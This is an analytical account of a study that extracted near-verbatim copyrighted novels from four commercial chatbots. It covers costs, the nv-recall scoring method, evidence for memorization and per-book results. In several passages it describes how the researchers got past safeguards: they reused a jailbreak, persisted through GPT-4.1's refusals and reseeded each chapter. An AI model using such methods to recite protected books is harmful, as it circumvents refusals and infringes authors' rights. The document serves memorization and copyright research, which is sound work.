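Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At those prices, the input cost about $87 and the output, the novel itself, less than $2. The researchers put the total at $119.97, which is an estimate because they had to divide daily bills among several runs. Most of the other $31 or so is probably an extra charge for long conversations, which appeared on their bills but was not explained in the public price list. Anthropic advertised savings of up to 90% for reusing stored input, which could have made the same run far cheaper.

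A failed run could cost as much as a successful one. The most expensive Claude run, on *Beloved*, cost $189.20 because the researchers paid for all 600 requests, even though hardly any of the output was Morrison's text.

The table gives the published figures for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Requests to continue | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 480 | 29.0 million | 118,000 | $119.97 |
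| Grok 3 | 52 | 2.1 million | 24,000 | $8.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 171 | 0.2 million | 105,000 | $2.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 0.4 million | 80,000 | $1.37 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini all returned most of the book, whereas GPT-4.1 stopped after one chapter, so its run cost little but produced much less of the text. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because only Claude's figures are consistent with each other. Grok's 24,000 output tokens would make about 18,000 words, but the researchers scored 72,000 words of its text. The published count probably covers only part of the run, in which case the real cost was higher. GPT-4.1 has the opposite problem, with 80,000 output tokens but only 4,300 words of scored text. Gemini's input averages about 1,200 tokens per request, far too few to include the full conversation each time. Either the program sent Gemini only the latest part of the conversation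 or the count omitted most of the input.

The figures also exclude the cost of finding settings that worked. The Gemini runs on this book cost $171.26 in total, about 70 times as much as the single run in the table.

### GPT-4.1 and the ends of chapters

Every GPT-4.1 run ended in a refusal, and none got past the first chapter. On *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model's last reply before refusing was "That is the end of Chapter One." It answered 61 requests for more text from *1984*, one for *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, and none for *The Hunger Games*.

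A model that refuses to continue after chapter one may still have memorized chapter two. To find out, the researchers ran a more intensive variant, treating each chapter as a separate book. They took the chapter's first sentence as a new seed, used the jailbreak again, and ran the loop to get the rest of the chapter. They were also more persistent when GPT-4.1 refused. Finally, they combined the matching blocks from all the chapters, counting each passage once.

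This recovered more text than the single runs had. GPT-4.1 must already have memorized the additional passages, so the main runs had measured how soon the model would refuse at least as much as how much it had memorized. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded from tests on a Llama model that training a model to decline such requests hides memorized book text without removing it.

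However, the variant gave the model more help. For a book with 17 chapters, such as the first *Harry Potter*, the opening sentences make up well under 1% of the text, but each one returns the model to the right place, so a model that drifts in chapter three gets a fresh start in chapter four. The variant also requires having the opening of every chapter, whereas the main procedure requires only the opening of the book. The higher figures for GPT-4.1 are therefore not comparable with the main results for the other three models.

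The researchers tried the chapter-by-chapter variant only on GPT-4.1, so nobody knows how much text the main runs missed on Claude, Gemini and Grok. Those three might well have returned more with it, because a run that drifts from the book in the first chapter doesn't really test whether the model memorized the tenth. Experiments on open-weight models had also found heavily memorized passages scattered through books that were not memorized as a whole.

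### Trials on the chat pages

The researchers ran all the scored experiments through APIs, but they also tried the procedure on the chat pages that ordinary customers use. In an early trial on the ChatGPT page, they obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not do reliably through the API. They report that the procedure also worked on Anthropic's chat page with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

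They suggest on this basis that their API figures may understate what customers can extract. That is plausible, since a company can give the same model different instructions and filters in each place. But they published no scores for these trials and do not say how many attempts they made. The main results also include no second-phase run of GPT-4.1 on *The Great Gatsby* to compare with the four chapters.

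## How the recovered share of a book was scored

A run could produce up to 251,000 words of text, which nearly always mixed exact passages from the book with small errors, repetition and material the model had invented. The researchers needed a single figure for how much of the book this text contained.

### Why an exact comparison fails

The standard 50-token test requires an exact match. Applied to a whole novel, the same rule would turn one misplaced comma into a failure.

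Cooper and colleagues had already encountered this problem in Llama 3.1 70B's near-exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The Books3 text has British spellings such as "Mummy", where the model wrote "Mommy". In its first chapter, Hagrid says "I'd best get this bike away", but the model wrote "I'll be takin' Sirius his bike back". The researchers found the model's line in editions printed before 2004. Later editions have a different line because the old one conflicted with the plot of later books. An exact comparison with the Books3 text would have counted the model's line as an error, although the model had reproduced a real edition of the novel.

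They therefore measured similarity with SequenceMatcher, a comparison tool included with Python. It calculates the ratio $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching items and $T$ is the total number of items in both texts. The Llama copy scored 0.992 when the items were words but only 0.934 when they were sentences, because one changed word makes a whole sentence a mismatch.

Ahmed and his co-authors could not reuse this ratio unchanged. Cooper and colleagues had compared two nearly identical texts, but much of the chatbots' output was new prose. Such prose shares thousands of words and short phrases with any novel, and the ratio would have counted them as matches.

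Some other common measures have the same problem. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. This is reasonable for a short passage, but over a whole book it counts many matches between common words. If "the" makes up 5% of the words in two unrelated novels of equal length, matching that word alone gives a recall of 5%, and other common words push it higher.

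Measures that require an unbroken match err in the opposite direction. Henderson, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, measured the longest run of tokens that a model's output shared with a book, and warned that this could understate copying that includes small changes. If a model recited a 300-page novel with one wrong word on every page, the longest run would be less than two pages, or under 1% of the book. The first-phase score has the same weakness, but it matters much less because the suffix is so short.

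Ahmed and colleagues therefore designed near-verbatim recall to tolerate small slips in a long passage without giving credit for scattered phrases.

### Preparing the texts

A program first removed typographical differences between the two texts. It made curly quotation marks straight, replaced the various dashes with a single kind, turned every ellipsis into three dots without spaces, and deleted the underscores that mark italics in Books3. It also put both texts into lower case, because some of the output had irregular capital letters. The researchers did not know how the companies' copies of the books were formatted, so a different style of quotation mark was not evidence about what a model had memorized.

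The program then split each text at spaces and line breaks, so a "word" includes any punctuation attached to it. Because "door" and "door," count as different words, a missing comma still prevents a match, as does a British spelling. The researchers deliberately kept the clean-up light and did not strip ordinary punctuation or reduce words to their stems.

The result was two lists of words, $B$ for the reference book and $G$ for the text the model generated. Their lengths are $|B|$ and $|G|$.

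### Finding the matching runs

SequenceMatcher finds the longest run of consecutive words that occurs in both lists. It then repeats the search on the words before that run in both lists, and on the words after it, until the remaining pieces have no words in common.

Suppose the book has "the old man walked slowly to the harbour and waited" and the model wrote "the old man went slowly to the harbour and slept". The longest shared run is "slowly to the harbour and", which is five words. The tool finds another match to its left, "the old man", but none to its right, where "waited" and "slept" differ. The result is two blocks, of three and five words.

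Each later search stays on one side of the earlier matches, so the blocks come in the same order in both texts and no part of the book belongs to more than one block.

### Joining and discarding blocks

A chapter recited with a slip every few lines produces many medium-sized blocks of matching text, while an invented story produces a great many blocks of one or two words. To tell these cases apart, the researchers joined blocks that were close together and discarded those that were still short, then repeated both steps.

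For two neighbouring blocks, let $g_B$ be the number of unmatched words between them in the book and $g_G$ the number between them in the output. The program joins the blocks if

$$\max(g_B, g_G) \le \tau_{\text{gap}} \quad \text{and} \quad |g_B - g_G| \le \tau_{\text{align}}.$$

Here $\tau_{\text{gap}}$ is the largest gap allowed in either text, and $\tau_{\text{align}}$ is the largest allowed difference between the two gaps. The second condition helps keep the program from joining passages that don't belong together. The length of a joined block is the number of matched words in it, excluding any words in the gap.

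| Pass | Largest gap | Largest difference between gaps | Shortest block kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 words | 1 word | 20 words |
| Second | 10 words | 3 words | 100 words |

For example, two blocks of 60 and 50 words might be 3 words apart in both texts. The first pass doesn't join them because the gap is too wide, but it keeps both because they are longer than 20 words. The second pass joins them into a block of 110 words, which is over the minimum, so all 110 count. If the second block had only 35 words, the joined block would have 95, and none of them would count.

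The order of the steps matters too. Two blocks of 90 and 15 words, again 3 words apart, would total 105 words. But the first pass would discard the 15-word block before the second pass could join them, leaving 90 words, which is too few.

The researchers give an example from Claude's output for *Frankenstein*. SequenceMatcher found six blocks in one passage, separated by small formatting differences. The first pass joined four, leaving three blocks that were each long enough to keep. The second pass joined these three into one. The passage spans 150 words of the book, and 141 of them count.

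A single strict pass would have left this passage in three pieces, all too short to count. A single loose pass could have joined short chance matches into chains long enough to count, because such matches are often within ten words of each other. The 20-word minimum removes most chance matches before the looser joining begins. In a passage from Gemini's run on *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, SequenceMatcher found several exact matches, but all were shorter than the minimum.

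The procedure tolerates small differences like those between the two versions of Hagrid's line. Before the word "bike", the Books3 text has four words where the older edition has five different ones. After "bike", the two texts differ by one word. The first pass would join "bike" to the text that follows, and the second would join that block to the text before it, as long as there were at least 20 matching words on each side. The whole passage would then count, except for the five words of the Books3 text that differ.

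A model can replace ten words in a row without ending a block, but skipping four ends it. For example, the Llama copy of *Harry Potter* left out the five-word line "There was a loud 'Oooooh!'" This leaves a gap of five words in the book and none in the output. Because the gaps differ by more than three words, neither pass would join the text on either side.

Joining two blocks adds no words to the total, so it affects the score only by keeping short blocks from being discarded. If a model skips a line in the middle of a chapter that it otherwise recites perfectly, the score is the same whether the program counts one long block or two.

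### From blocks to a percentage

If $K$ blocks remain after the second pass and block $k$ contains $m_k$ matched words, the total number of extracted words is

$$m = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k.$$

The researchers calculated three further figures from this total:

$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}, \qquad \text{missing} = |B| - m, \qquad \text{additional} = |G| - m.$$

Near-verbatim recall is the extracted share of the book. "Missing" is the number of words in the book that the procedure did not find in the output, and "additional" is the number of words in the output that it did not match to the book.

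For Claude's run on *The Great Gatsby*, $|B|$ is 48,177, $|G|$ is 52,192 and $m$ is 46,972. The nv-recall is therefore 97.5%, with 1,205 words missing and 5,220 additional.

The names of the last two figures are slightly misleading. When a model changes one word in a recited paragraph, the original word counts as missing and the new one as additional, as expected. But if it recites a genuine passage in the wrong place, or in pieces that are too short, the whole passage can count as both missing and additional. Repeated text also counts as additional. Claude's output for *The Great Gatsby* repeated long stretches of the novel, so a good part of the 5,220 additional words is text from the book.

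The percentage also depends on which text serves as the reference. Cooper and colleagues cut the front matter and everything after the last chapter from their copy of *Harry Potter* before comparing it with the model's. The chatbot study's published clean-up steps don't include this trimming. If the Books3 files contain copyright pages or advertisements, each would slightly lower the score of a model that recited only the story.

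The published figures for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* are slightly inconsistent. The headline nv-recall for Claude is 95.8%, but the detailed results list 76,001 extracted words out of 82,382, which is 92.3%. The corresponding figures are 76.8% and 74.0% for Gemini, and 70.3% and 69.0% for Grok. A reference text about 3,000 words shorter would explain the differences for Claude and Gemini, but not for Grok. For GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, the main text gives zero extracted words, but the detailed results give 226. The researchers probably scored some runs more than once, with slightly different texts or settings. These differences are all under four percentage points, so they don't affect the main findings, but the scoring isn't precise enough to justify the decimals in the headline figures.

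### How the researchers chose the thresholds

The researchers tried several values for the gaps and minimum lengths. For each, they looked at how the results changed and how long the surviving blocks were, and read comparisons of the books and the output. They also calculated the Levenshtein distance between matched blocks, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other.

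They concluded that lower minimum lengths and a wider gap in the second pass would also have been reasonable, but chose the strictest settings that still kept passages differing only in punctuation. They preferred to miss some genuine extraction, which would only lower the score, than to count a coincidence and make a false claim about what a company's model had memorized. That makes sense for a study of whether extraction is possible at all. They describe these checks only in general terms, so a reader cannot tell how far a given score would rise with looser settings.

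One possible weakness is that the thresholds limit each gap but not the total amount of unmatched text. In the most extreme case, the first pass could build a block from 20 single words with two unmatched words between each pair, and the second could join five such blocks across gaps of ten words. The resulting 330-word span of the book would count as near-verbatim even though only 100 of its words matched.

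This is very unlikely to happen by chance, because a hundred words would have to appear in the right order and almost the right distance apart. The researchers also tested a stricter rule for the first pass, which joined two blocks only if the words in the gap were nearly the same in both texts, such as one word with different punctuation. It made no substantive difference to the results, so they left it out. A typical block is probably much closer to the *Frankenstein* passage, in which 94% of the words match, than to the extreme case.

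### What the score misses

The requirement that blocks come in order can exclude a great deal of genuine text. Peters gives a small example in *difflib*, the manual page for the module that contains SequenceMatcher. Comparing the letters of "tide" with those of "diet" gives a ratio of 0.25, but comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5. In the first case, the tool starts by matching the "t", which is the last letter of "diet", so "diet" has no letters after it left to match.

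The same thing can happen with chapters. Suppose a model recites chapter ten of a ten-chapter book first and then chapters one to nine. If the longest unbroken run is in chapter ten, the tool matches that run first. Chapters one to nine come before the run in the book but after it in the output, so the tool can't match them. The score would cover only chapter ten, although the model had recited the whole book. The researchers point out that running the procedure again on the unmatched text could find such passages. They did not do this for the published scores, which may therefore be too low.

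Frequent small changes can also reduce the nv-recall to zero. Suppose an output matches the book for 90 words, departs from it for 15, and repeats this pattern to the end. About 86% of the words match, but the gaps are too wide to join and every block is too short to count, so the nv-recall is zero. If the matching stretches were 110 words long, about 88% of the words would match and the nv-recall would be 88%.

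Strict thresholds can therefore remove most of the matching text from a patchy recitation but almost none from a nearly perfect one. As a result, the scores probably exaggerate the difference between books recovered almost whole and those recovered in fragments. A model trained on a different edition from the one in Books3 would also lose matching text if the editions differed often enough.

Counting repeated text only once is easier to defend, because otherwise a model that recited the first chapter of a ten-chapter book ten times would get a recall of about 100% for a tenth of the book. But additional text does not lower nv-recall, so a high score does not mean that the output is a clean copy. In one run on *The Hobbit*, Claude's nv-recall was 70.2%, but only 40% of the 167,153 words in its output counted as matches. In another, Gemini's nv-recall was 5.2%, although 86% of its much shorter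 output matched Tolkien's text.

Claude's output would be a poor substitute for reading *The Hobbit*, since more than half of it is repeated, displaced or invented. Even Claude's copy of *The Great Gatsby*, at 97.5%, was not pristine, according to the researchers. A measure such as ROUGE-L can account for additional text by combining recall with precision, the share of the output that matches. Recall is more relevant for judging how much text a model had memorized, but how clean the copy is matters more for whether anyone would use it in place of the book.

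The score also describes a single output, so it does not measure how likely another run is to produce the same text. Cooper and colleagues later estimated that probability for short near-verbatim passages in open-weight models.

### Very common words

SequenceMatcher has a default setting that could affect these scores, and the researchers do not report whether they changed it. According to the current manual page for Python's *difflib*, if the second sequence has at least 200 items, the tool ignores any item that makes up more than 1% of that sequence when searching for similarities. In an English novel, this would apply to perhaps a dozen words, such as "the", "and", "to" and "of", which together make up roughly a quarter of the text.

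The rule was meant for comparing computer code, where lines such as "else:" and "return" recur constantly. Python's *Issue 2986*, a developers' discussion of the problem, includes an example of how badly it can fail. A string of one x and 199 y's, compared with a string of 199 y's, correctly scores 0.9975. If one more y is added to the second string, making it 200 items long, the score drops to zero because the tool now ignores every y. In Python's *difflib.SequenceMatcher not matching long sequences*, a user reported that the tool failed to match long stretches of nearly identical text, and that disabling the rule seemed to solve the problem. Peters (2010), in *Issue 2986*, agreed with another developer that users should be able to turn the rule off, and Python 3.2 added an option to do so. The manual now advises users to consider using this option, depending on their data.

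These failures occurred when the tool compared individual characters. A long text uses so few different characters that almost all of them each make up more than 1% of it, which leaves the tool with hardly anything to search for. The effect should be much smaller with whole words, because most distinct words in a novel are rare.

The tool looks for the longest shared run that contains no common words, then extends it in both directions for as long as the neighbouring words match, including common ones. In the sentence about the old man, if "the", "to" and "and" were too common, the tool would start with "old man" and extend it to "the old man". It would then find "slowly" and extend it to "slowly to the harbour and". The blocks would be the same as before.

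The setting therefore probably made almost no difference for a book that a model recited nearly whole. It could matter more when the output contained only a few genuine passages. The tool might then start from a chance match, such as a string of names that recurs throughout the book, and could exclude a real passage elsewhere because blocks must come in order. Such an error would usually make the score too low. The rule cannot make different words match, so it could not have created the long blocks behind the high scores.

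The order in which the researchers gave the two texts to the tool would also matter, because the tool checks only the second text for common words. Their notation lists the book first and the output second. If their program used the same order, the rule never applied to outputs of fewer than 200 words, such as GPT-4.1's 132 words for *The Hunger Games*. The researchers have published their comparisons of Claude's output with *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, so others could rescore those two with the rule on and off. But both outputs are nearly complete recitations, and the rule is more likely to affect the scores of patchy ones. The researchers mention no published comparisons for those.

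## Why a long match is taken as proof of memorization

None of the four companies has published its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the data contained a passage that Claude reproduced. Ahmed and colleagues inferred this from the output. By definition, a model can memorize only text it was trained on, and extraction means recovering memorized text, so any extracted text must have been in the training data. The researchers still need evidence that a given match is extraction. They accept that it is only if the match is so long and so close to the book that memorization is by far the most plausible cause.

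*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) discusses whether a model can legally be a copy of its training text. It argues that if a model outputs a long passage that nobody gave it, the passage can only have come from the model's parameters. This assumes that the model did not compose the same words by chance and that the text did not reach it some other way.

### The odds of a chance match

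Suppose a model has never seen a passage but guesses each token correctly half the time. The shortest match that Ahmed and colleagues count is 100 words, or about 130 tokens. The chance of getting them all right is

$$0.5^{130} \approx 7 \times 10^{-40},$$

or about 1 in 10^39. For 50 tokens (about 38 words), the minimum that Nasr and colleagues had accepted for ChatGPT, it is about 1 in 10^15. A long output gives chance more opportunities, but not nearly enough. Comparing every position in a 100,000-word output with every position in a 100,000-word book gives ten billion pairs, and the chance of even one match would still be only about 1 in 10^29.

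The result depends heavily on the assumption that a model has a one-half chance of guessing each token correctly. A model that guessed 90% of tokens correctly would get 130 in a row about once in 900,000 attempts, which is no longer negligible over a whole book. But unseen prose is much less predictable than that. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on Emily Henry's 2025 novel as a control, the most predictable original passage had a probability of about 10^-16 for 50 tokens, even when the model was given hundreds of tokens of the preceding text. That is just under one half per token, so the assumption fits the most predictable passage in a new novel and overestimates the model's chances on the rest.

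Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a formal test in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They run the same procedure on text the model may have memorized and on similar text it cannot have seen, and claim memorization only where scores on the first are higher than scores on the second can explain. They tried the test on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after.

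With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the older passages, compared with an estimated 1.84% of unseen ones. Predictability alone would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed 0.74% of the older passages and only one of the 5,000 newer ones, which turned out to be in the training data. Passing the first phase of the book study required only about 21 tokens, which is closer to the 10-token length, where false matches were common.

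The same paper compares books in Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The researchers first removed older text that the new books quote, including lines from Poe's "The Raven". Each new book's most predictable remaining passage of 50 tokens had a probability between 10^-27 and 10^-21. Even at the upper end, someone sending a thousand requests a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95% sure of seeing the passage once. This is a good answer to the common objection that a language model, like a monkey at a typewriter, will eventually produce any text.

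These figures may not apply exactly to the chatbots, for two reasons. First, the commercial models may predict unseen prose better than Llama, and Ahmed and colleagues could not check this without token probabilities. Second, 1 in 10^39 is the chance of an exact run, but near-verbatim blocks may contain small gaps, which makes a chance match more likely by an amount nobody has calculated.

The obvious remedy would be to run the second phase and the scoring on a novel that no model had seen. The study's control failed the first phase, so it never went through either step. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticizes another study of book memorization for a similar omission. That study controlled for the format of the task but had no control to show how many of the matches it counted were false.

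The failed runs are a partial substitute. In five of them, Gemini and Grok wrote about 79,000 words in total without producing a near-verbatim block. Imitating a novel's characters and plot evidently does not easily produce 100 matching words. But these five runs are by definition the ones with no matches, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

### Other ways the text could have reached the reply

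A model that searched the web for a book while replying could recite it without having memorized it. Ahmed and colleagues do not mention web search, though it would have been better to say whether it was on. It was very probably off, because APIs of this kind normally require the developer to switch it on, and the settings the researchers list do not include it.

The results are also better explained by memory than by web search. All four models failed on the control novel, which had been on sale for at least two weeks when the experiments began. A model with web access could probably have found its opening in an online sample. Claude is unlikely to have drifted so far from *Beloved* if it could look the novel up. The trials on the chat pages are weaker evidence, because chat pages often have search built in and the text of *The Great Gatsby* is free online.

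A model may have memorized a widely quoted passage, like the first line of *1984*, from quotations alone. This is still memorization, and the passage was still in the training data, but the match isn't evidence that the model memorized the rest of the book or was trained on it.

Microsoft had not trained Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, so its results give some idea of how much a model memorizes from quotations. Cooper and colleagues measured its coverage at 1.38% for *The Hobbit* and 0.36% for *The Hunger Games*. But Llama 2 13B, a model of similar size that Meta had trained on both books, scored only 2.38% and 0.37%. Models this small memorize little of these novels even when trained on them, so the comparison can't show how much a larger model would learn from quotations.

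Longer matches are better evidence of memorization. Quotation might explain GPT-4.1's 108 matching words from the opening of *The Hunger Games*, but it cannot plausibly explain a block of 6,658 words from *Harry Potter*.

Sample chapters, reviews, study guides and fan sites could together contain much of a popular novel, and a model might join the pieces. This explanation is harder to rule out. But to recite a book nearly whole, the model would need excerpts covering almost all of it and would have to learn their order. It would still have seen nearly all of the words in training, so this explanation casts doubt only on whether the training data included a complete copy.

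Some prompts give the answer away. Chatbots told to "repeat after me" copy unseen text as well as they copy training text, as Cooper and colleagues confirmed with 3,000 passages of each kind. They also tested a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. On Llama 2 13B, it worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training, so success with this method isn't evidence of memorization.

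The requests in the book study did not supply the answer in this way. The researchers changed them at random, without using the held-back suffix, and a prefix of a sentence or two cannot contain enough information to determine the next 76,000 words.

Even when Cooper and colleagues gave models 800 tokens of real text as a prefix, the models could not complete any passage unique to Henry's novel. This result counts against the view that whoever writes the prompt puts the text there, since a long enough prefix should then make a model complete any book. The economist Tyler Cowen has expressed that view by comparing prompting to measuring a toothpick so precisely that the digits, once decoded, spell out today's *New York Times*.

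### Models that completed deleted text

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) challenge this inference most directly in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each time it produced the next 25 exactly. This gave them 151,598 memorized sequences of 50 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test. The new model still completed 40% of the sequences.

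They also tried stricter deletion, removing any stretch of training text that shared even a short run of tokens with a memorized sequence.

| Shared run that triggered deletion | Training text left | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Many of the surviving sequences came from templates, such as a study-guide site's citation format or a genealogy site's page about a surname, which appeared in the training data in many versions with different names and dates. Others were quotations, such as the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which survived in copies with slightly different punctuation or missing words. Most of the sequences were unlike the text of a novel. The researchers picked six at random, searched for near-copies, and found some for each.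 After the strictest deletion, the model mainly completed simple patterns such as alphabets, multiplication tables and lists of dates. The researchers found no case in which a model had arrived at the deleted text creatively.

The test also covered only 25 tokens, or about 19 words. The researchers report similar results for 50-token completions, but their table repeats the same four percentages to the last decimal, which looks like a copying error.

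In a second experiment, they built training data to get around the usual definition of a copy. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each and trained existing models on those versions. When they replaced about half the tokens in each version at random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original exactly. Training on separate 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed, and only some models succeeded with 100-token pieces. This suggests that models have difficulty assembling a long text from short fragments, although the experiment was artificial and larger models generally did better.

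Together, these results show that a match does not prove that the exact string was in the training data. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that the passage was there in a slightly different form, which is all that Ahmed and colleagues need to show. The near-copies of a passage of 100 words or more from a novel are other editions, faulty scans and long quotations of the same book, rather than unrelated texts that follow the same template with a few names changed.

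Cooper and colleagues object that work of this kind wrongly treats near-copies as absent from the training data. But Liu and colleagues themselves attribute most of the surviving completions to near-copies, so the disagreement is more about what counts as being "in" a dataset than about what happened. Percy Liang co-wrote both papers and the book study.

The deletion experiment implies that a company could truthfully say it had removed every exact copy of a passage, and its model might still reproduce that passage.

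### What a match reveals about the training data

Showing that the recovered words were in the training data does not prove that the data contained a whole copy of the book, or that the copy came from a particular source.

A long match is very strong evidence that the model memorized the text, exactly or almost exactly. The evidence is strongest for blocks of thousands of words and weaker for those barely over the minimum, but even 100 words is well beyond the length at which false matches were common in the Wikipedia test.

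Ahmed and colleagues claim that a whole book was in the training data only for the four books that Claude returned almost completely: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. For all other runs, they limit the claim to the text they recovered. This limit is sensible, because a model that recites part of a first chapter may have learned it from a free sample. Claude could have learned the four books from excerpts that together covered nearly all of the text, but complete copies are a much simpler explanation. Gemini and Grok each returned more than two thirds of *Harry Potter*, so they also seem likely to have trained on complete copies of it, though the researchers do not claim this.

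Failing to extract the rest of a book does not show that the rest was absent, as Pythia 12B's very low coverage of *Harry Potter* illustrates.

The researchers compared the output with text from Books3, but a close match does not show that a model learned from the Books3 file. The same novels circulate in other collections, including the pirate library LibGen, and companies can also buy them.

Llama 3.1 70B was trained on Books3, but it wrote Hagrid's line about the bike as it appears in older editions, a version it presumably learned from a copy or excerpt outside Books3. Such differences can sometimes reveal which edition a model learned from, but not whether the copy came from a shop, a scanner or a pirate site. Finding that out would require the company's own records.

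## What was recovered from each model and book

*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was the only book for which more than one model returned over 15% of the text. Ahmed and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8% of it, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. All four figures are nv-recall, the share of the book that a model returned in long, almost exact blocks.

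The table gives nv-recall for the twelve books that passed the first phase on at least one model. The figures come from the researchers' detailed results. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, these are slightly lower than the headline figures. A plain 0 means no block reached the 100-word minimum.

| Book | Words in book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
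| *The Great Gatsby* | 48,177 | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | not attempted |
| *1984* | 100,024 | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 69,704 | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 82,382 | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *The Hobbit* | 95,343 | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 198,267 | 35.6% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 99,964 | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
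| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 73,566 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 292,416 | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 97,759 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0 | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 139,537 | 0.8% | 0 | 0 | failed first phase |
| *Catch-22* | 174,344 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | failed first phase |

Of the 45 runs in the table, 34 returned 10% of the book or less, and 18 returned under 1%. The median was 2.0%. Claude produced eight of the eleven runs above 10%. The other three were Gemini's and Grok's runs on the first *Harry Potter* book and Grok's run on *The Great Gatsby*.

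### Claude's results, from nearly everything to nearly nothing

Claude returned the first four books in the table almost whole, over two thirds of *The Hobbit*, and about a third each of *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* and *The Hunger Games*. It returned the least of *Catch-22*, of which only 243 words counted, in one or two blocks.

The researchers used the same settings for every book they tested on Claude, except for a higher request limit on *The Hobbit*. Differences within Claude's column are therefore easier to interpret than differences between columns. They probably reflect mainly how strongly Claude had memorized each book, although a single early error can also make a run diverge from the book's text.

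Gemini, Grok and GPT-4.1 each returned under 3% of *Frankenstein*, even though the book is in the public domain and widely available online.

Some of the middling figures reflect when a run ended more than how much the model had memorized, because the length of the output limits the score. Claude's run on *Goblet of Fire*, for instance, hit its limit of 600 requests before the output reached half the novel's length, and about 73% of that output counted toward the score. A longer run would probably have recovered well over the 35.6% in the table.

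Gemini's 9.4% for *The Great Gatsby* is a similar case. The output was only 5,635 words, so the score could not have exceeded 11.7%, and 80% of what Gemini wrote matched Fitzgerald's text. By contrast, Claude's run on *The Da Vinci Code* produced 87,552 words, enough to cover more than 60% of the novel, but only 1,081 of them counted toward its score.

### Shares, word counts and the longest blocks

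The percentages also don't show how much text a model returned, because the longest book on the list is six times as long as the shortest. Grok returned 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words, which would fill roughly 14 pages at the first *Harry Potter* book's number of words per page. GPT-4.1 returned 4.0% of *Harry Potter*, but that is only about 3,200 words. Claude returned 70,660 words of *Goblet of Fire*, which is 35.6% of the book, and 46,972 words of *The Great Gatsby*, which is nearly all of it.

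The percentage is a better measure of whether a model can reproduce a whole work, while the word count is a better measure of how much of an author's text the model produced. The matched text from all 45 runs totals about 664,000 words, of which Claude produced about 482,000. The first *Harry Potter* book accounts for 76% of Gemini's matched words and 63% of Grok's.

For four of the books, the researchers also published the length of the longest near-verbatim block, in matched words.

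| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 | 9,070 | 6,337 | 821 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 448 | 275 | 474 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 571 | 1,816 | 205 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 138 | 836 | 0 |

The longest of these blocks, at 9,070 words, came from Gemini. It covers about 11% of *Harry Potter*, or some 33 pages, with at most small errors. The longest string that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was about 700 words, but they required an exact match, whereas a block here can contain small gaps.

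Claude returned more of *Harry Potter* than Gemini did, but its longest block was shorter. A single skipped line ends a block, so the length of the longest block depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are.

The shortest results consist of blocks close to the minimum length. Gemini's matched text from *A Game of Thrones* totals 355 words and its longest block is 138, so there must have been exactly three blocks. Grok's result for *Goblet of Fire* is exactly 100 words, and one fewer matching word would have reduced the score to zero. Passages this long are still good evidence that the model memorized those lines, but they fall far short of a whole book.

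### Output that resembled the books without matching them

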